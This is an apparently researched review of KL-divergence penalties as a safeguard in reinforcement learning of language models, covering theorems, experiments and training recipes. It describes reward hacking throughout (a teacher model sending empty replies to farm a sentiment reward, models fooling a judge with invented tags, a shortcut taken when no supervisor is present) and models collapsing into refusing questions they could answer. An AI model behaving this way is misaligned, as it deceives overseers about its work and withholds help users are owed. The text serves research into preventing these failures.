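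They prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. Any program that describes the trusted people well can be given an extra instruction to start maximising the reward once a certain event happens. The original and modified programs make identical predictions until then, so data from before the event can't favour either one. If the extra instruction takes Δ bits, the modified program's weight stays at 2^−Δ times the original's until the event happens.

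When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the whole sequence of reward-maximising behaviour at least about 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimiser would give it. A policy that switches to that behaviour is at most Δ × ln 2 nats from the imitator, or about 0.7 nats per bit, and this bound does not grow with the length of the task. (The paper's statement of the theorem divides by ln 2 instead, which gives a looser bound.) A policy could also behave exactly like the imitator until the event, leaving its entire KL budget for afterwards.

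More training data helps very little. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so the simplest one that hasn't takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

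The smaller Δ is, the more worrying the theorem is. The paper describes the fixed part of Δ as small, since it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but does not calculate it. If the added code took 100 bytes, or 800 bits, the bound would be 555 nats, and the theorem would be no argument against a budget of 20 nats. It would matter more for long tasks, because a policy that drifts by 0.025 nats per token passes 555 nats after about 22,000 tokens.

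The theorem also assumes that the policy can find the dangerous strategy, and it matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network may generalise quite differently from it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is unrealistic, but argue that if ideally careful reasoning has this problem, developers should be wary of systems that reason more and more carefully. Their argument is a reasonable ground for caution, but it is not a prediction about any current model.

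Replacing the KL divergence with another measure may not help. Cohen and colleagues examine total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. Under a limit on that distance, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more probable, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A limit on the KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference.

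### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether any of this happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues had the base model Mixtral-8x7B play both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher's side with PPO. The teacher's reward after each student reply was a sentiment classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

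They first tried an ordinary penalty per token but could not find a good coefficient. Once the teacher discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning at all. They then built a policy network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

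With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5. Shorter exchanges left room for more of them, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it used almost the whole budget moving in that direction.

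Most of the distance came from the first few empty replies. After that, the base model predicted more silence because the transcript already showed the teacher being silent several times. This is a general weakness of the anchor on long tasks. The reference model assigns each new token a probability given everything the policy has written so far, so once the policy has established a strange pattern, continuing it may add very little distance.

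GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge, and no people rated the conversations, but a weak judge can still distinguish a conversation from a series of blank lines.

The small number of runs is a more serious limitation. Cohen and colleagues did three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it makes sense for studying what a competent optimiser would do within 10 nats, but a developer who wanted to know how often training goes wrong would need to count it.

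The evidence that the teacher moved far from human behaviour is indirect. A distance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They did not measure this, and web text may include many broken or half-empty transcripts. The reference was also a base model, and a supervised fine-tuned model, the more common choice, would probably give repeated silence a much lower probability, so the same budget would allow less of it.

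Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment confirms only part of their argument. The teacher learned to be silent often, a simple behaviour that was possible under the reference model. But silence is simple whether or not it is the best way to earn this reward, so the experiment does not support the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

### An imitator that asks for help

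The proposed remedy is to change the reference to a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose three plausible models give a dangerous action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, and give an ordinary action the rest. An imitator that averages the models equally gives the dangerous action 1%. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero, gives the ordinary action 98%, and has a 2% chance of asking a person for help instead.

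Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the KL budget from a pessimistic imitator, a rule they sum up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the set of candidate models includes the correct one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people it imitates do. A policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from those people, so limiting its KL divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from them. An ordinary reference model cannot provide this guarantee.

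The developer can lower the threshold for calling a model plausible until the set is as likely as they want to include the correct model. But a larger set produces more disagreement, and therefore more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in earlier work that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, so requests become rarer over time. They could still be a burden. For example, the guarantee allows the probability of asking at action t to be t^−0.34, which would mean about 14,000 requests in the first million actions.

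Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator for a language model. The exact version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues could not test even an approximation. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Models that share most of their training data could easily make the same mistake. The remedy also limits how far a system can surpass people, since it restricts the policy to things people might do.

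### Total distance and distance per token

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the average distance per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Switching to silence uses about the same amount of the budget however long the silence lasts, so the longer conversation gave the agent more time to benefit from it. The researchers conclude that developers should think about total distance rather than distance per token.

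When an agent acts in an environment, the divergences of its individual actions add up, on average, to the divergence between complete histories of actions and results. This is because the environment responds to the policy and the reference model by the same rules, so its probabilities cancel in the log-ratio. If the total divergence is K nats, the policy can make an outcome certain only if the reference model reaches it with a probability of at least e^−K. That is one task in 22,000 for 10 nats, and one in 485 million for 20 nats.

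The difficulty is choosing a limit that suits a long task.

| Tokens in the task | Total distance at 0.02 nats per token | Allowance per token with a total of 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 10,000 | 200 nats | 0.002 nats |
| 100,000 | 2,000 nats | 0.0002 nats |

A limit of 2,000 nats rules out almost no worrying behaviour. An allowance of 0.0002 nats per token leaves hardly any room for harmless changes in wording, let alone better work. With β fixed, a penalty summed over the response becomes stricter per token as tasks get longer. If the training code averages the penalty over tokens instead, the total distance can grow with task length, and the developer may not notice because the average looks the same.

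### Small changes that add up

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps per task, and each step carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The agent will make at least one such mistake in 18% of tasks. If training raises the chance per step to 1%, that share rises to 87%, even though the trained agent's KL divergence from the original is only 0.014 nats at each step.

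Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose measuring the difference in where a policy ends up. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × average of Σ γᵗ × [1 if the policy takes action a in situation s at step t, otherwise 0]

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. An average reward is the mean reward over all pairs of situation and action, with each pair weighted by its occupancy.

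Their main theorem concerns a proxy reward that has a correlation of r with the true reward, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average over the policy's occupancy of μ(s, a) divided by the reference policy's occupancy, minus 1. To prove this, subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. What remains has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy, and changing the policy can raise its average by at most the square root in the formula. Any further gain in the proxy must come from true reward.

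For example, if r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.125.

The theorem applies only if the policy never enters a situation that the reference policy never reaches. Choosing the right coefficient also requires knowing r, which depends on the unknown true reward. Even with the right coefficient, the bound may be useless for improving the policy. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

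They also prove that a penalty on the average divergence per action cannot give such a guarantee, whatever its coefficient and for any f-divergence. In their counterexample, each step in a good situation has a small chance of leading permanently to a bad one, and the policy doubles that chance. As the chance per step shrinks and the number of steps grows, the average divergence approaches zero, but the policy still spends noticeably more time in the bad situation. The total divergence would not approach zero as the average does, which is another reason to add up divergence over the whole task.

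### Results in simulated environments

In one test, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured health risk, but the proxy prioritized the price of insulin. A policy could stay close to the reference policy at each decision by giving only slightly less insulin, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

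The table shows true reward in four environments, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands. In three of the four environments, the proxy reward omits something important or measures the wrong thing. For example, the traffic proxy rewards average speed, which a car can raise by blocking a slip road forever.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic response | Glucose control | Tomato-watering gridworld |
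|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty per action | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In glucose control, the per-action KL penalty prevented disastrous results but did not improve on the reference policy at any of the 14 coefficients tested. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the traffic task, however, the per-action penalty worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalty, so the problem does not affect every long task equally.

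The occupancy penalty also needed careful tuning. In glucose control, it beat the reference policy at only three of seven coefficients, all within a factor of five of one another. At the largest coefficient, the result was −113.3, much worse than the reference policy. An ideal optimiser would have stayed near the reference policy at that coefficient, so imperfect training probably caused the poor result.

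Laidlaw and colleagues also ran an RLHF test, in which an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward and a 70-million-parameter one supplied the proxy. The true reward was 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. Each prompt received a single response, so the test compares the two penalties but does not measure behaviour over long tasks.

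The difference in average reward was small, but the chi-squared penalty was more reliable. Models trained with it beat the reference model at five coefficients spanning a factor of 100, while those trained with the KL penalty beat it at only two neighbouring coefficients. At the KL penalty's best coefficient, one of the five runs exploited the reward and won only 12% of comparisons with the reference model, as judged by GPT-4o mini. All five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54%.

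The chi-squared divergence averages probability ratios rather than their logarithms, so it increases much more when rare responses become common. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the KL divergence is about 0.06 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 10. This makes the chi-squared divergence a natural candidate for guarding against the heavy-tailed errors that a policy can exploit while barely increasing the KL divergence.

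### How far can an occupancy penalty be trusted?

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's situations and actions from those of the reference policy. They used its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancies. If the discriminator is poor, the penalty can miss the situations it should discourage.

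Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that, with the original training schedule, some policies still entered situations that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator more thoroughly made this much less common. Liu and colleagues also point out that the original experiments selected the coefficient with the best true reward, which a developer could not do in practice. The results above therefore show what an occupancy penalty can achieve when the true reward can be measured.

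Their alternative trains the policy against the worst true reward that would still have a given correlation with the proxy. This improved worst-case results, and the true reward remained competitive. The comparison is somewhat generous, though, because the worst-case scores exclude runs that enter situations the reference policy never reaches, where the worst possible reward has no lower limit.

A penalty on occupancy also has the basic weakness of any anchor, since real improvement may lie as far from the starting policy as exploitation does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. They compared a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy that exploited the proxy, and checked whether any penalty coefficient would give the policy trained on the true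 reward the best penalised score.

In one gridworld, where a switch makes worthless rocks look valuable, no coefficient worked in any of ten runs. In the other gridworlds, the share of runs with a workable coefficient ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the environment, the divergence and how random the policies were. Opryshko and colleagues scored only these three policies, so training with the penalty might have found a better compromise.

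The two groups' results for tomato watering suggest that the penalty works when a much better policy is very close to the reference policy. The occupancy penalty succeeded for Laidlaw and colleagues, but Opryshko and colleagues later found a workable coefficient in at most 30% of runs. Laidlaw and colleagues had made their reference policy by training on the true reward and then adding a 10% chance of a random action, so a much better policy was very close to it. A developer who wants an agent to do something new will seldom have such a starting point.

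Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. Before the agent learns from a new experience, the method forecasts the policies that training would produce with and without it, and rejects the experience if including it would lead to a lower return by the agent's current estimate. In seven simulated tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. But the method needs initial experience free of exploitation, and it fails if the agent's estimate already assigns high value to the wrong thing.

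### Language models on long tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a model that only writes text, the KL divergence summed over tokens equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the two divergences to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Whether the two measures agree depends on how the developer describes a situation. If the description is the complete transcript, including every tool result, the environment's probabilities cancel as before and the measures still agree. The occupancy measure differs only when the description is coarser, such as which files exist or how much money is in an account. Differently worded routes to the same harmless result then count as one, so changes in wording no longer use up the limit. But the penalty doesn't protect against anything the description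 leaves out.

There is good evidence that the ordinary KL penalty can help on short tasks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a small language model to judge answers to school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, the policy soon learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented most of this, though the paper's own method reached higher accuracy. Each problem needed only one answer, so small changes had little chance to build up over many actions.

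There is much less evidence about language models on long tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted nine gridworlds into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in some of them. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward the models observed and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Larger models, different prompts and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem. None of these interventions varied the KL penalty, so the results cannot show whether keeping the models close to their starting point would have helped.

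There is some reason to doubt that staying close to the starting model would have prevented the failure. Çağatan and Zhao attribute it to the models' initial competence, which led them to settle on a rewarding strategy before discovering a safer one. An anchor would pull them back towards the behaviour they started with. Several leading models also went wrong before any training in the gridworlds. In one environment, where a shortcut carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present, GPT-5 mini's average observed reward was 28.1, but it scored 13.4 on the hidden measure. Keeping a fine-tuned model close to one that already behaves this way would preserve the problem.

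No published experiment appears to compare per-token, total and occupancy penalties on language-model agents in long tasks. The simulated environments give good reason to expect that a small average distance per token will be poor evidence of safe behaviour over thousands of actions. They give less reason to expect an occupancy penalty to solve the problem, because patients' glucose levels are easy to describe and measure, while the ways an agent could do damage on a company's computers are not.

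## Is the penalty a safety mechanism or a tuning setting?

A fuse is a safety device because it prevents a specific failure, a current strong enough to set the wiring on fire. An electrician chooses its rating based on what the wire can carry, it still cuts the current when a surge is stronger, and a sensible owner keeps it even if it often interrupts the heater. The same four questions apply to the KL penalty. Does it prevent a failure that someone can name? Do developers set its strength based on what they know about that failure? Does it hold as optimisation gets stronger? Do developers keep it when it lowers performance?

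Researchers describe the penalty both ways. Cohen and colleagues see it as an attempt, so far unsuccessful, to stop a system from doing what trusted people would never do. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, treats it as a way to control how far training changes a model, with a coefficient that developers tune. Tuning the coefficient for the best score is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect the model to behave well.

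### Which failure does it rule out?

The penalty discourages text that the reference model would be unlikely to write, not bad behaviour as such. For example, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a model to write cheerful continuations when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured whatever people rated lowest. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model sought low ratings while the penalty kept its writing natural.

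The labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The penalty worked as intended here, since explicit prose is fluent and the reference model could evidently write it. When rewards are normally distributed, the limit on how far the reward can rise is also the limit on how far it can fall, so a penalty that allows improvement also allows equal harm. In this case the penalty probably made the outcome worse by keeping the text fluent, because gibberish would not have been offensive.

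Monitoring the KL divergence might not have helped either. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that researchers track it during training because a very large value can indicate a bug. Here, a working penalty would have kept the value normal. As a remedy, Ziegler and colleagues proposed letting any labeller halt training, much as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

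The penalty can fail to prevent a model from refusing every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward meant to discourage made-up answers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With λ = 3, a model that maximizes expected reward should answer whenever it is more than 75% likely to be right.

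Write v for the log-odds that the model answers a question, v₀ for the reference model's value, and σ(v) for the probability of answering. The penalty pulls v back towards v₀ with a strength of

β × σ(v) × [1 − σ(v)] × (v₀ − v)

When the model almost never answers, σ(v) is close to zero. The penalty's pull and the reward's pull both contain this factor, so both nearly vanish, and the model can stay stuck for a long time.

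A policy that refuses everything is also close to the reference model. If the reference model declines 12% of questions, a policy that always declines is only ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats, away. If the reference model is right on 60% of the questions it answers, then with λ = 3 it loses 0.6 points per answer on average, and refusing everything beats the reference model on the penalised objective at any β below about 0.25. Che and colleagues put typical RLHF coefficients between 0.001 and 0.05, well below that threshold.

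Their proof of the collapse assumes that all questions share a simple internal measure of confidence, and they say its full sequence-level version does not cover an ordinary transformer. But they did observe the collapse in a real 1.5-billion-parameter model, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run of a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. Their remedy is to change the task rather than the penalty, so that the model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold.

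### How do developers choose β?

In the early papers, researchers set β for practical reasons rather than by first finding out how far a policy could move before a particular failure began. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In the style tasks, they adjusted β to keep the policy about 6 nats from the reference for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful continuations. They did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare.

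Their controller raises β when the policy's distance from the base model is above the target and lowers β when it is below. At each step, it subtracts the target from the current distance, divides by the target, and limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of that number, so β changes by at most 2% per step. A developer who knew a safe distance could use the same controller to hold a policy there, but Ziegler and colleagues did not derive their targets of 6 and 10 nats from any estimate of where harm begins.

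Lambert reports that practitioners later moved to a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, no penalty. The training library TRL no longer includes its version of the controller, and another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

There are better-founded ways to choose the penalty's strength. The amount of preference data suggests a KL budget, and the occupancy theorem gives a coefficient based on the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. But each needs a number that developers rarely know. A simpler method is to find when the policy's measured improvement stops being real. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that split the preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The policy was trained against one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains stopped carrying over to the other. This method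 detects when a policy exploits errors specific to one reward model, but it can miss errors that both models share because they were trained on the same people's judgements.

Some developers openly choose a weak penalty and rely on a separate test to check that the model still works. *Euston* (2026) describes using β = 0.001 to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical claims are true. The paper calls this coefficient low and says that a separate test of the model's general abilities is therefore essential.

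### Does the code apply the stated penalty?

A reported β means little if the code applies a different penalty from the one in the formula. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, this is common. The two estimates of the KL divergence that developers use most are, for each token,

K1 = ln(π/ρ)

K3 = ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π)

The K1 and K3 estimators both average to the true KL divergence over the policy's own responses. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that InstructGPT's developers used K1, while DeepSeekMath, the project that introduced GRPO, used K3.

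Besides the value of the divergence, training needs its gradient, which is how the divergence would change if the network's parameters changed. A change in the parameters alters both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy writes that response, and both affect the average. Code that subtracts the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in how often the policy writes each response. Code that adds the estimate to the loss, the quantity the optimiser directly reduces, accounts only for the change in the log-ratios of responses already sampled.

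With K1, the part that comes from the log-ratios averages to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ π ∇ln π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0

K1 gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward. In the loss, it adds noise but no penalty. GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, which produces the gradient of KL(ρ ‖ π) at each token. This is the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's.

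| Estimate and position | Average effect | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The stated penalty | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Unstable at several coefficients |
| K3 in the reward | The stated penalty minus the opposite-direction one | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| K3 in the loss | The opposite-direction penalty | Stable, with lower scores |

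These results come from training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the differences were 16% and 4%. The same β may constrain a model more strongly in one version than in the other, which could account for part of the gap. The researchers say they cannot yet explain the gap.

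The direction matters a lot for safety. Suppose a policy that chooses a single token gives 90% of its probability to one that exploits the reward and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

| Exploit's probability under the reference model | Stated penalty, KL(π ‖ ρ) | Opposite direction, KL(ρ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 nats | 2.2 nats |
| One in a million | 12.1 nats | 2.3 nats |
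| One in a trillion | 24.5 nats | 2.3 nats |

The main reason to think of the stated penalty as a safeguard is that it grows as the exploit becomes less likely under the reference model, while the opposite-direction penalty hardly changes. However, the opposite-direction penalty more strongly preserves everything the reference model already does, including its faults. In the earlier harmful-response example, the optimum at β = 0.1 cut the response's rate from 1% to about one in two million. Under the opposite-direction penalty, the same reward would cut it only to about one in 1,100.

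These figures are for a single choice of token and assume perfect training. Over a long response the penalties add up, and the estimates become noisy for tokens that the policy now rarely samples. If Li, Cao and colleagues used GRPO's usual version, the mismatch may also help explain why their penalised models lost more accuracy than the exact formula predicts. The unintended direction can sometimes be better. Che and colleagues point out that it would stop the model from sliding into refusing everything, because the divergence grows without limit as the model stops answering.

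*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the K3 gradient by multiplying each estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. That ratio changes with the parameters, so the gradient includes the missing part. Other developers can put K1 in the reward, but *A Comedy of Estimators* lists different settings for this in each of three popular libraries. Outsiders can't tell which penalty a model had if its technical report gives β without saying how the code uses it.

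### How much does a limit on distance guarantee?

The penalty does well on the third test if the code is correct and the reference model and β stay fixed. The limit on distance then doesn't depend on how effective the optimiser is, how long it runs, or what is wrong with the reward.

A limit of K nats on a prompt restricts how common any kind of response can become. The table shows the highest frequency a response could reach if the reference model gives it 1% of the time, or once in a million times.

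| Distance from the reference model | Response that starts at 1% | Response that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% |

The bound is useful only when it is very tight. Even if divergence from the base model is limited to 0.1 nats, a disaster that occurs in one in a million of the base model's responses could occur in 1.2% of the fine-tuned model's. The same limit prevents a good behaviour that starts at 1% from rising above 8%, so a developer who wants large improvements has to loosen the bound and give up most of the guarantee.

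The coefficients in use guarantee much less. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty outweighs any possible gain once the average distance from the base model exceeds 1/β nats, so typical coefficients of 0.001 to 0.05 guarantee only a limit of between 1,000 and 20 nats. Many policies stay well below this limit, but for reasons other than the guarantee. Because the limit applies to the average over prompts, a policy can also move much further on a few of them.

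Researchers also disagree about what the penalty does within the limit. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance from the base model, though training may take longer to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues measured this and found no such benefit. Lambert agrees that the penalty doesn't remove overoptimisation, and calls it unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

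### What happens when the penalty lowers performance?

The result of the fourth test is fairly clear from recent technical reports. The table's entries for GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, follow the descriptions in Lambert's lecture.

| Model or recipe | Penalty towards a reference model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | None | "To accelerate RL improvement" |
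| Kimi K3 | None | Not stated in the lecture |
| TMax | None | A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward |
| Mellum 2 | None | Other large open systems leave it out |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Varies by domain, weak or absent for mathematics | Better performance |

TMax is the clearest case. Its developers, who include Lambert, saw that the penalty made a failure less severe. They still removed the penalty because it lowered the reward, which makes sense if the penalty is a performance setting.

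In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe training JetBrains' 12-billion-parameter coding model without the penalty. They justify this by common practice, saying that recent large open systems "have converged on omitting this term" and citing OLMo 3, Qwen3 and the DAPO method among others. They don't report a comparison of training with and without the penalty.

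Lambert offers a better argument for removing the penalty than that it slows training. Verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, so the penalty has less to protect against. Kojic and colleagues also chose automatic checks to avoid a noisy reward model, though their system includes a language model that grades free-form answers.

Even a correct reward leaves much of a model's behaviour unspecified, as an example from the Mellum 2 report shows. Mellum 2 has one version that reasons at length and another that is meant to answer briefly. In an early run, the brief version began to write long passages of visible second-guessing, full of "wait" and "let me check". The developers then reduced the reward for correct answers in proportion to the number of such words. Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3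 in the run without this rule.

The rule worked because somebody had noticed the habit and could write down its symptoms. A penalty for moving away from the supervised model might have discouraged the habit even if nobody had noticed it, but Kojic and colleagues did not test this. If the second-guessing helped the model get answers right, a small β would probably not have been enough to discourage it.

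Developers do keep limits that training needs. Mellum 2's training ignores any token whose probability differs too much between the software that generates responses and the software that updates the model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO with and without a KL penalty towards the policy that had generated the samples. This penalty only limits the size of each training step, and removing it made GRPO's errors increase during training when rewards were rare.

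The anchor can serve the same purpose. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested training on responses from a policy several updates old, a common way to save time. Some of these runs were unstable without a penalty, and a small penalty towards the original model (β = 0.005) stabilised them. When the responses came from the current policy, smaller coefficients gave better scores, and training without a penalty scored best on a code-reasoning task. A developer who follows results like these will keep the anchor only when it raises the score, regardless of its effect on safety.

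### Protecting behaviour that nobody rewards

The best argument for treating the penalty as a safety mechanism is that developers don't have to list the failures they want to prevent. They can write a reward against a fault only if they have thought of it. If the reference model behaves well, a penalty for moving away from it protects all of its good behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

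In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four domains, then asked it general questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. Because this was supervised fine-tuning, the penalty measured divergence on the training examples, not on the model's own responses.

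| Harmful training data | Misaligned general answers, no penalty | With penalty | Harmful answers in the trained domain, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions by at least 90% in every case. The model also learned less from the data, but harmful answers in the trained domain fell by only 31% to 62%, so reduced learning cannot easily explain the whole effect. Each figure comes from a single run. Kaczér and colleagues tried several coefficients, looking for a good balance between preventing misalignment and learning the task, so their choice at least took into account the failure that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

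How much the penalty limited learning depended on how strange the new task was. When the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators, ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with the penalty stayed at its starting accuracy of 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language that models rarely see in fine-tuning, the penalty raised accuracy slightly, from 41.6% to 44.6%. In a small test of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a penalty with β = 0.1 reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers could probably accept the last two results, but not a default penalty that makes some harmless tasks impossible to learn.

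Adding good examples worked better overall. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% extra data, choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers to general questions to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned both the narrow task and the swapped operators. Unlike the penalty, this method requires misaligned models for selecting the data, but the selected data also worked in a domain that those models had not covered.

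A penalty also protects a model only during training that includes it. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that a small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a penalty that starts strong and weakens during training, to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits from apparently unrelated data. The paper presents the choice of strength and timing as a trade-off between learning the task and suppressing the trait.

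Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model admits that it has failed to solve a problem in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to report its failures on arithmetic puzzles, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to reward it only for correct solutions. Over 20 runs without a penalty, the final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the rate at which they admitted failure ranged from 26% to 90%, depending on chance events in training. A developer who looked only at puzzle scores would have thought the models were nearly equivalent.

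The researchers then added a penalty with β = 0.04, but only on well-formed responses that gave a wrong answer. The standard deviation of the admission rate across runs fell from 19 percentage points to 9, while the average rate hardly changed. Part of this drop came from slower learning. At an earlier checkpoint, when the unpenalised runs had the same average puzzle score as the penalised runs, their standard deviation was 14 points.

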